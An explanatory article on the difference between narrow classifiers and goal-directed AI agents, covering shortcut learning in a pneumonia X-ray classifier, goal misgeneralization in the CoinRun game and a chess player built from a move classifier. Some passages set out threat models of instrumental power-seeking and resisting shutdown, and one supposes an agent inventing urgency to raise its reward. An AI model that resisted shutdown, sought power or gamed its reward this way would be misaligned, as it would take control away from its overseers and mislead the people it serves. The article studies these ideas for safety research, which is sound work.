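# Narrow Classifiers and Goal-Directed Decision-Making Systems in AI Safety

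## What classifiers, agents and general systems are

In artificial intelligence (AI), a classifier is a system that takes an input, such as an email, and returns a label for it, such as "spam", or a probability for each possible label. An agent is a system that chooses actions over time to achieve a goal and adjusts them to what it observes. For example, a program that runs someone's inbox in order to get meetings booked is an agent. The difference matters in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, because many accounts of an AI catastrophe concern agents, usually ones with abilities across many fields. The boundary is not always firm, since engineers can turn some classifiers into agents with a modest amount of extra code.

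### Classifiers

Mathematically, a classifier is a function that takes an input x and returns p(y | x), the probability of each possible label y given that input. For the spam program, x is a message and y is either "spam" or "not spam". A typical output might be 0.97 for "spam" and 0.03 for "not spam".

To train the program, developers collect a fixed set of messages that people have labeled, and adjust the numbers inside the function until its probabilities match those labels as closely as possible. A common penalty for each message is the negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the correct label. The penalty is about 0.03 if the message above is spam and about 3.5 if it is not, so confident mistakes receive large penalties. The developers then run the program on held-out data, which are labeled messages not used in training, and count its errors.

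The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed an image classifier called the Perceptron in 1957, as Hardt and Recht (2021) recount in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*. It took a picture of 20 by 20 pixels, multiplied each pixel by a coefficient, added up the results, and assigned the picture to one class if the total was positive and to the other if it was not. After each mistake, it adjusted its coefficients slightly. The New York Times reported in 1958 that the Navy, which had paid for the work, expected its successors to walk, talk and be conscious of their own existence. Hardt and Recht regard pattern classification as a driving force behind later advances in areas such as image recognition, speech recognition and machine translation.

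This kind of training does not depend on what happens after the program outputs a label. Message 501 stays the same whichever label the program gives message 500, so the program cannot lower its error by making future mail easier to sort. In deployment, however, spammers rewrite their messages to get past the filter. The mail then differs from the training data, which researchers call distribution shift, and the error rate on held-out data becomes a poor guide to the filter's accuracy on new mail.

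### Policies, rewards and agents

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. For the inbox program, the situation is the current state of the mail and the calendar, and the actions include sending a message, proposing a time and waiting. At each time step t the agent observes the state s(t) and takes an action a(t). One step later it receives a reward r(t+1), which is just a number, and finds itself in a new state s(t+1) that depends partly on what it did. The designers choose the reward: here, say, 1 for every meeting booked and 0 otherwise. Success is the return, which in the simplest case, as lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) put it, is the sum of the rewards:

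R(t) = r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T)

where T is the last step. Reinforcement learning is training that strengthens whatever behavior led to a higher return.

Adding up rewards over time changes which actions look good. Suppose that offering a client a single slot books a meeting three times in ten and otherwise ends the exchange. Asking first which days would suit the client earns no reward today but leads to a booking tomorrow six times in ten. If each booking counts as 1, the single slot has the higher expected reward today, but the question has the higher expected total, 0.6 against 0.3.

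A policy is also a function from inputs to outputs, so its form does not always show whether a system is a classifier or an agent. The difference lies in the loop around the function. The inbox program's outputs change its later inputs, and its training rewards the consequences. It can therefore raise its score by influencing the people it deals with, which the spam filter could not do. If only bookings count, inventing urgency or pestering clients may raise its score, even though nobody asked for either.

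People use the word "agent" much more loosely than this. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no accepted definition, and the leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic emphasizes language models that direct their own processes and use of tools. Philosophers tend to emphasize goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents, "very roughly", as systems that have goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals.

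Lassiter and Bent rate systems on five dimensions and usefully separate goal-directed behavior from autonomy. A spam filter that deletes mail without human review is highly autonomous but pursues no goal. An inbox agent has little autonomy if its owner must approve every message, even though all its drafts are meant to secure bookings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and shows how developers can vary the user's role while keeping the model, tools and environment the same.

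Goal-directedness, the extent to which an outcome explains a system's behavior, is also a matter of degree. LawZero, a research organization working on AI without goals of its own, thinks agency rests on affordances (roughly, the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and says all three vary by degree. Researchers have proposed formal measures of goal-directedness, but for most purposes it is enough to ask whether a system would change its actions if they stopped leading to the outcome.

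Inbox agents already exist. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) examines agents built on language models that send email, manage files and run commands on a computer. They handled these sub-tasks without help, but could not reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence or when to defer to their owner.

### Generality is a separate axis

Generality is the breadth of tasks a system can do. It varies independently of goal-directedness, which gives four combinations.

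| | Assigns labels or probabilities | Steers toward an outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Narrow classifier: a spam filter | Narrow agent: a game player such as AlphaGo |
| **General** | General predictor: a language model fresh from training on text | General agent: a language model equipped to plan and act across many kinds of task |

AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, chooses moves in order to win and can do nothing else. A language model fresh from training on text is nearly the opposite, with broad scope but little goal-direction. It takes a passage and returns a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, so it is a classifier with a very large set of labels. "Predictor" is a better name, because the passage can concern anything people write about. Tarsney notes that language models are not particularly agentic on their own, but describes how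 they can become part of an agentic system. A user states an objective, the model writes a plan, and other software, usually called a scaffold, carries out the plan and returns the results so that the model can revise it.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) belongs somewhere in the bottom row, but definitions differ on where. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) is the best-known attempt to sort them out. It rates performance and generality separately. Performance starts at Level 0, no AI, and Level 1, "Emerging", which is about equal to an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems must reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, and a Level 5 "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A system is also either narrow or general, and a general system must reach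 its level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023 the paper rated ChatGPT as "Emerging AGI".

Autonomy has its own six-step scale, from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. A system does not need a high autonomy rating to count as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways to define AGI, rates the scheme highly for stating this explicitly.

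Most definitions of AGI require a general system but don't specify whether it is a predictor or an agent. Shane Legg, one of the people who popularized the term, described a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. A general predictor could in principle satisfy his definition, which Morris and colleagues match to "Competent AGI". OpenAI's charter asks for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which they match to "Exceptional AGI". Much paid work consists of seeing a project through, so this definition points to a general agent. A test from the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI system has several months to turn $100,000 into $1 million, also points to a general agent. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) defines AGI as combining autonomy, generality and intelligence, and proposes that developers avoid combining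 all three.

"Levels of AGI" does not rate goal-directedness separately. A toxicity detector, which labels abusive comments, is in the same narrow column as AlphaGo and only two performance levels below it. The autonomy scale does not separate them properly either, because it measures how people use a system. A chess program used as a training partner counts as a "collaborator", even if every move it makes is aimed at winning. The scheme was built to track progress and does that well enough, but assessing risk requires a separate rating for goal-directedness.

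A later Google DeepMind framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), comes closer. It divides cognition into ten faculties, one of which, executive functions, covers planning and other abilities that support goal-directed behavior. It distinguishes all such abilities from propensities, which are what a system tends to do, so a system may be able to plan very well but have no settled tendency to pursue anything. The framework also recommends testing the whole system, including its tools. The same language model can therefore appear in both cells of the bottom row, depending on the software around it.

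Some researchers reject this vocabulary. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that people are specialists in what evolution required of them, so a machine that matched human abilities would not be strictly general. They point out that even the best human chess player is weak next to an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replies that the brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The table does not depend on who is right, because it relies only on the claim that some systems can do far more kinds of task than others.

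### Why goals matter for catastrophic risk

Many threat models, meaning accounts of how AI could lead to disaster, rest on the claim that almost any goal makes the same few subgoals useful. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, illustrates this with a chess robot. If the robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play once someone turns it off, then it has a reason to prevent that. By the same logic, it has a reason to acquire resources, copy itself and resist changes to its goal. Researchers call these instrumental subgoals, and nobody has to program them in. A goal of booking meetings would make them useful too. A highly capable agent whose goal differs from what people want has a reason to take power from them. The argument doesn't apply to the spam filter, because its training never rewarded it for anything that happens after it gives a label.

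Tarsney models ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its preferences at random, with no outcome favored in advance. To see how strong the tendency might be under this model, suppose shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on lets the agent choose between two others. Each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, so it prefers to stay on with probability 2/3. If staying on keeps nine outcomes open instead of two, the probability is 9/10. Tarsney concludes that the idea of power as a common subgoal contains some truth but may predict little, because one often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing its goals. The idea predicts more for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power. Developers also do not choose goals at random, and much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far training narrows the range of likely goals.

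Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to a different step. He argues that even if power would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would advance many of Thorstad's own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that artificial agents will lack such competing concerns, or hold them too weakly to keep them from seeking power. Thorstad finds that the leading arguments fail to show this. His objection leaves the danger unproven but does not show that agents are safe, so what a particular agent values, and how strongly, needs to be investigated case by case.

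A classifier can contribute to a catastrophe too, when someone acts on its output. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) describes judges who receive a statistical prediction about a person under arrest and then decide whether to release or detain them. In a missile-warning center, a false label could start a war even though the software has no goal. Morris and colleagues expect the risks from narrow systems to come mostly from such human actions, whether accidental or malicious. They associate misalignment, in which a system's goals differ from those of its users, with fully autonomous AI.

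The urgency of the problem of general agents depends partly on timelines, which are probability distributions over when AI will reach a stated level. Aguirre reported in March 2025 that forecasters with good track records gave AGI "by some definition" a 25% chance of arriving within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five.

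## An X-ray classifier and a game-playing agent that learned the wrong rule

Training data often fit more than one rule. If every wolf photograph in a collection shows snow and no other photograph does, a program can label the collection perfectly by detecting either wolves or snow, and its score will be the same either way. Relying on the snow is an example of what researchers call shortcut learning, in which a program uses a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. Both classifiers and agents can learn the wrong rule this way. Two well-documented cases are a pneumonia classifier from 2018 and a video-game agent from 2021, which failed differently once conditions changed.

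### The pneumonia classifier

By 2018 neural networks were reading chest X-rays with promising accuracy, but researchers had usually tested them on images from the same hospitals that supplied the training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested classifiers on X-rays from other hospitals as well. They collected 158,323 X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained classifiers on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both together, and set aside a fifth of the patients at each of those two hospitals for testing. They used the Indiana images only as an outside test.

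They measured performance by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The classifier trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH images and 0.695 on images from Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new images from there and 0.717 on NIH images. Both also did somewhat worse on images from Indiana than on new images from where they were trained, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the differences could have been chance.

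The classifier trained on both hospitals did about as well within each hospital as the single-hospital versions, with an AUC of 0.805 on new images from Mount Sinai and 0.733 on those from NIH. Its AUC on the two sets combined was much higher, at 0.931, but most of this apparent gain came from comparing X-rays across hospitals. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so the hospital was a strong predictor of the label.

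About 91% of the pneumonia images in the two collections came from Mount Sinai, but only 20% of the images without pneumonia did. A program that ignored the lungs and gave every Mount Sinai image a high score and every NIH image a low one would therefore have an AUC of roughly 0.86. Given one image with pneumonia and one without, it would rank them correctly when the first was from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, which happens about 73% of the time. In another 25% of pairs, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half, adding about 0.125 to the AUC. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

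A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Another network separated Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The researchers noticed only after looking through the images by hand that the two departments used scanners from different makers, and that the system stored one maker's images with the colors inverted.

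This does not prove that the pneumonia classifier used the hospital as a clue. To test that, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. They varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
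|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced version of the classifier, trained on data in which the hospital did not help predict pneumonia, did equally well on X-rays from familiar hospitals and from Indiana. The more the hospital helped predict pneumonia, the better the classifier scored on familiar hospitals, while its Indiana score fell below that of the balanced version. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the effect followed.

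The damage depends on how a hospital uses the scores. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening program that had to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases. At that threshold, the classifier trained on both hospitals correctly cleared 71% of the pneumonia-free images from those hospitals but only 23% of those from Indiana, where it would have raised about 2,900 false alarms to find 38 cases.

### Medical classifiers since 2018

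Newer models still have this problem. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested several current chest X-ray models, including foundation models, which developers train on very large collections and then apply to many tasks. The researchers used an image generator to add one disease to X-rays that showed none. Every model changed its scores for diseases that the edit was not meant to add. The least affected, Ark+, still ranked images 20 to 58 percentile points higher for the other diseases after the generator added a lung mass.

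Part of that shift may be legitimate. For most of the other diseases, radiologists found an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images edited to show them, and a model should respond to an enlarged heart that is really in the picture. But this doesn't easily explain why adding fluid in the lungs changed the predictions for a hernia. When Cooke and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of real and edited images, it relied much less on these shortcuts and improved on five of six diseases in outside tests. It also developed a milder, opposite fault, tending to underrate one disease when another was present.

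Classifiers can also still easily detect where a medical image came from. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a classifier that could tell four widely used X-ray collections apart almost perfectly. In pathology, where models analyze microscope images of tissue, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) reports that a simple classifier could identify the medical center from one model's internal representation of an image with 99.3% accuracy.

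It is harder to establish how much a given model depends on a shortcut. A collapsed lung is a common example because the usual treatment, a chest drain, is often easier to see than the collapse. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier network that had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. When they tested a newer model, MedCLIP, the scores were much closer, at 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. But they also inspected five images that software had labeled as having no drain and found drains in three, so labeling errors may be hiding part of the effect.

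*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) returns to the mechanism that Zech and colleagues isolated. Most earlier remedies tried to remove the shortcut from the network's internal representation. This one leaves it there and adjusts the predicted probabilities to what they would be if the disease were equally common in each group, for instance among patients with and without drains. In experiments on collapsed lungs, it beat the alternatives by a wide margin. However, developers have to know which groups to correct for, and nobody at Mount Sinai had suspected the scanners.

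### The agent that ran past the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game for measuring how well agents cope with levels they have not seen. The character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Pits, monsters and other obstacles lie between them, and touching one ends the level. Only collecting the coin earns a reward.

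In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, then placed the coin at random positions. The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin and picked it up only when it ran into it by chance. The paper's final version, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gave the fault its current name.

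Let R be the reward for getting the coin and R′ an imagined reward for reaching the right-hand end. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so R and R′ are equal on every level and no amount of reward can distinguish them. Once the coin moves, a policy that is good at earning R′ may earn little of R. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent keeps its skill in the new levels but behaves as if it were maximizing R′, even though it was trained on the correct reward, R.

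Koch and colleagues suggest that training might favor the wrong rule because moving right is simple and progress toward the end of the level can guide the agent at every step, whereas the coin gives a reward only once.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The trained agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more than the 55.5% achieved by a program that takes no input from the screen and alternates between moving right, jumping right and dropping right. In one level, the trained agent ran past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

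Another replication confirms that the agent was collecting coins by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) made the coin invisible and found that the agent's average reward over 1,000 games barely changed.

### Moving the coin during training

The obvious remedy is to train on some levels where the two rules call for different actions. Koch and colleagues trained further agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of levels. Agents trained with a larger share of these levels were less likely to run to the end without the coin. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each training level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level, including places where it had never found one.

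This fix also worked for the pneumonia classifier, where equal disease rates broke the link between hospital and label. It has the same weakness in both cases, because someone has to anticipate which features happen to go together in training. Shah and colleagues point out that people often fail to do this even for image classifiers.

A more automatic approach changes how training selects levels. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward. Suppose the coin is away from the end in one level in 1,000, and getting it is worth 1. An agent that always runs to the end then loses at most 0.001 on average, and training that stops slightly short of the optimum may never correct it. The alternative is to minimize the worst regret, where regret is the best possible reward on a level minus the reward the agent got. A level in which the agent runs past a reachable coin has a regret of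 1 however rare it is, so training will concentrate on it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralization can survive approximate training on the average reward but not approximate training on the worst regret. In simple grid worlds, methods based on regret were more robust, although they did not always find the policy that minimizes the worst regret. The approach also requires a game that can generate levels where the coin is away from the end.

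Armstrong and colleagues, some of them at the company Aligned AI, tried to repair an agent after training. Their proprietary method used unlabeled images from 50 levels where the coin had been moved to produce two candidate rewards, one for reaching the end and one for getting the coin. A person chose one, and the agent trained further on it. The agent then got the coin in 71.7% of levels, which was better than the blind program, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins.

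### How far the contrast holds

One definition of goal misgeneralization covers both the pneumonia classifier and the game-playing agent. Shah and colleagues apply the term to any learning system that could do the intended task in new conditions but whose behavior fits a different task, whether or not the system represents a goal internally. They list the pneumonia classifier as an example, with "detect hospital" as its goal. This definition fairly describes the training fault, which was the same in both systems, but it leaves out what happens after the system produces an output.

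Misreading an X-ray, like mislabeling an email, doesn't change the next input. If a classifier misreads a fraction e of n patients, and each error causes harm c on average, the expected harm is n × e × c. A hospital can estimate e by running the classifier on its own labeled images. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent's skill at jumping over pits takes it further from the coin. Its errors are steps in a single course of action, which a more skillful agent would follow more reliably.

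An agent that competently follows the wrong rule can do worse than an incompetent one. Shah and colleagues showed this with an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did little. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles well, followed the bot and was penalized repeatedly. It scored far below an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own reward falling. CoinRun does not show this difference, because an agent that fell into the first pit would also miss the coin.

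Agents can also create the new conditions themselves. In another of their games, an agent collected apples for reward and shields for protection from monsters. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In longer but otherwise identical games, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed instead of apples. These examples are small and mostly purpose-built, and Shah and colleagues say they provide little evidence about how often the fault will occur in practice.

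A classifier's errors can cluster, so "one error at a time" understates the risk. Suppose 20 hospitals have 50 pneumonia cases each and a classifier misses 5% of the total. If the misses are independent, it misses two or three cases per hospital on average. If they all occur at one hospital whose scanner produces unusual images, it misses all 50 cases there, and the overall error rate is still 5%. Real errors do cluster in this way. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) describes a comparison of ten pathology models in which the mistakes were traceable to features shared by images from the same medical center.

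Shortcuts can also cause errors on the patients who most need a diagnosis. A classifier that detects collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains will do well on patients doctors have already treated, but may miss the untreated patient in the emergency room. Zech and colleagues warned of this, and added that such a classifier might pass tests at other hospitals, because they use drains too. A test on new data therefore reveals the fault only if the shortcut and the disease don't always appear together in those data. The same is true of CoinRun, where one batch of levels with moved coins exposed the problem. Neither system was inherently easier to test, but their errors accumulate differently. A classifier can repeat the same error across thousands of patients, but unlike an agent, it doesn't take actions that lead to the next one.

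It is also unclear whether the CoinRun agent pursued an outcome at all. Koch and colleagues tested this by making the wall at the end of the level permeable. An agent aiming for the end should have stopped there, but this one went straight through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the network that estimated future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, so its estimates did not match the agent's behavior. "Move right and avoid obstacles" describes the agent better than "reach the end", and is closer to a habit than a goal.

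The agents' behaviour in their other games is harder to explain as habit. In one game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. After the researchers moved the cheese, the agent still went to that corner. The layout of the maze differed each time, so it could not have got there by always moving in the same direction. In another game, an agent earned rewards by opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Koch and colleagues call something a goal if it helps to predict what the system will do, whether or not the network represents it. By that standard,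 there is a stronger case that the key collector has a goal than that the CoinRun agent does. Later tests that look for goals in other ways have added to the debate.

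## A chess player built from a classifier

The CoinRun agent learned from reward but behaved as if it had a habit rather than a goal. By contrast, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network only to classify chess moves by how good they are, and adding one line of code turned it into a player that steers toward winning.

Chess engines normally choose a move by searching through sequences of possible moves and replies and evaluating the position at the end of each. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could play without searching.

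### Training the classifier

The team downloaded 10 million games people had played on the website Lichess. They gave Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, 50 milliseconds to evaluate each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish 24 years.

Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The team converted these into a chance of winning:

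win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. The researchers then divided the range from 0% to 100% into 128 equal bins, each about 0.8 percentage points wide. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the bin for each move. Its input is a description of the board plus one move, and its output is a probability for each of the 128 bins. The training penalty was similar to the spam filter's, except that the researchers spread each label slightly over the neighboring bins, which made the penalty smaller for a near miss than for a large error.

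On its own, the network is a narrow classifier. The team shuffled the positions, so the network never played a game during training and, like the spam filter, had no influence on its next input.

### From scores to moves

To get a player, the researchers added a rule: play the legal move with the highest expected value. Let s be the position, a a move, z(i) the win percentage at the center of bin i, and p(i) the probability that the network gives to that bin. The expected value of the move is

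Q(s, a) = p(1)z(1) + p(2)z(2) + … + p(128)z(128)

and the program plays whichever legal move a has the largest Q(s, a).

Here is an invented example with three legal moves and, to keep it short, three bins instead of 128.

| Move | Probability of 10% bin | Probability of 50% bin | Probability of 90% bin | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 50% |
| Capture a pawn | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 54% |
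| Sacrifice the knight | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 60% |

For the sacrifice, the sum is 0.35 × 10 + 0.05 × 50 + 0.60 × 90 = 60, so the program gives up the knight. The wide spread of probabilities for that move reflects the network's uncertainty about Stockfish's evaluation, and the rule doesn't account for that uncertainty.

The classifier and the rule together map each position to a move, which makes them a policy. Adding the rule does not change the network, but it determines what the program does with the network's knowledge of chess. If the rule picked the lowest value instead of the highest, the same network would produce a player that tried to lose.

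The rule also depends on ordinary code that lists the legal moves. When Ruoss and colleagues had the network score all 1,968 moves in its vocabulary, the top-scoring move was legal in only 0.5% of positions from ordinary games. The network was never trained on illegal moves, so its scores for them were meaningless.

The team also trained a version of the classifier that evaluated only positions, not moves. Code then tried each legal move and picked the one that led to the position rated worst for the opponent. With the same amount of training data, this version played about as well as the one that scored moves.

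### How well it plays

On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many game points. The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest three reasons for the gap. People usually resign when they are clearly losing, whereas bots play on and give the program more chances to make a mistake. Bots may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. People and bots on Lichess seldom play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

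The team also ran its own tournament and tested the programs on 10,000 chess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found the whole winning sequence.

| Program | Searches while playing? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270-million-parameter classifier | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, value network only | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
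| Leela Chess Zero, value network only | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela Chess Zero | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine built on the same approach. A value network estimates how good a position is.

On puzzles, the classifier almost matched AlphaZero with search. Memorization can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. The classifier was weaker in full games. Its rating was 412 points below that of Stockfish, the engine that labeled its training data, and at that gap it would score roughly one point in twelve against it. Search added more than 400 points to both AlphaZero and Leela, so scoring moves well did not fully replace search.

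These comparisons are rough because the programs were trained differently and receive different amounts of the game's history. *Mixture of Masters* reports in its 2026 survey of chess models that the Leela team's Chessformer networks, which have at most 240 million parameters, surpass this classifier.

### Winning positions that it fails to win

The player sometimes fails to finish off an opponent when it is overwhelmingly ahead. For a forced checkmate, Stockfish reports the number of moves needed instead of a score, and the team labeled all such cases 100%. In one game, a smaller version of the player could force checkmate in three moves or in five. Both options fell in the top bin, and it chose the slower one.

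Choosing a slower win does no harm if the program follows it through. But the program keeps no record of its earlier moves, so it may switch to a different winning line each turn. The longer this continues, the more chances it has to make a serious mistake, which can lead to a draw or even a loss.

The problem arises because a score of 100% means only that a strong player could win from that position, and this player might not. This usually doesn't matter, because the moves have different scores and picking the highest looks just like trying to win. But when several moves tie, the scores don't show which one brings the win closer. A player pursuing a win would stick to one plan, or at least choose the shortest.

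This flaw comes partly from the choice of labels. If the team had labeled checkmate in three slightly higher than checkmate in five, the same kind of classifier and the same rule would have favored the faster win. This player's persistence depended on differences in the labels, and all won positions had the same label. The flaw therefore doesn't rule out building a persistent player from a classifier.

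The team fixed the problem by bringing back search. If the top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of them Stockfish ranked highest. The network receives only the current position, so it cannot tell when a move would repeat a position for the third time and draw the game. The team added code that set the value of any such move to 50%.

### Look-ahead without search code

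A program without search code may still look ahead. A deep network carries out many steps of computation between input and output, and some of them could calculate future moves. Researchers have investigated this in Leela's policy network, a classifier whose labels are moves. It takes a position and returns a probability for each legal move.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied this network without its usual search. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not, since these were the most likely to require look-ahead. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook. If the network looks ahead, it should represent the rook move internally while choosing the knight move.

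To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, and recorded the network's internal activity on the altered board. They then copied that activity into the network's calculation for the original position, one square at a time. In one layer, copying the activity for the square where the player's next move would land (the rook's square in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That is enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

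They also found a component that passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, setting one number in this component to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5. A reduction of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of that type.

Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal activity as input. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead (the player's next move after the opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not computing the move by itself.

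Interfering with the representation of a future move changed the network's choice, which is good evidence of look-ahead. But the researchers chose difficult puzzles that the network had solved, and they followed only one line of play in each. The results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move (the player's own fourth), though the signal there was weak. In 609 puzzles with two roughly equal options, disrupting the square for a later move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other, which suggests it considers both. Cruz says he cannot determine whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Some components he studied respond to particular patterns of moves, and one matters mainly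 when checkmate is near.

A network may work out the winning line and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela's policy network would choose if its calculation stopped after each of its 15 layers. In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the correct move first but the final output did not. They repeated Jenner's tests on 8,648 such positions and found that look-ahead was working much as it did in the puzzles that the network solved.

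Most of the abandoned solutions began with a check or a capture, and 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. In 68.3% of cases, the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and his coauthors attribute this to a learned preference for playing safely, such as by protecting its king. This preference usually helps but is wrong in these positions. When they adjusted the network's activity to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a general set of puzzles, the same adjustment fixed 519 failures but caused 129 new ones.

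Leela's policy network learns to match the results of a search. When the researchers ran that search on the abandoned puzzles, it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training target was not at fault. The network also has a second output, which estimates who will win. In 97.0% of these puzzles, that output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. Sandmann and colleagues found that adding enough search corrected the choice, so the complete engine pursues a win more reliably than its policy network does alone.

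Nobody has shown that the DeepMind classifier looks ahead in the same way. Jenner and colleagues consider it possible, because the two networks are similar in design and strength.

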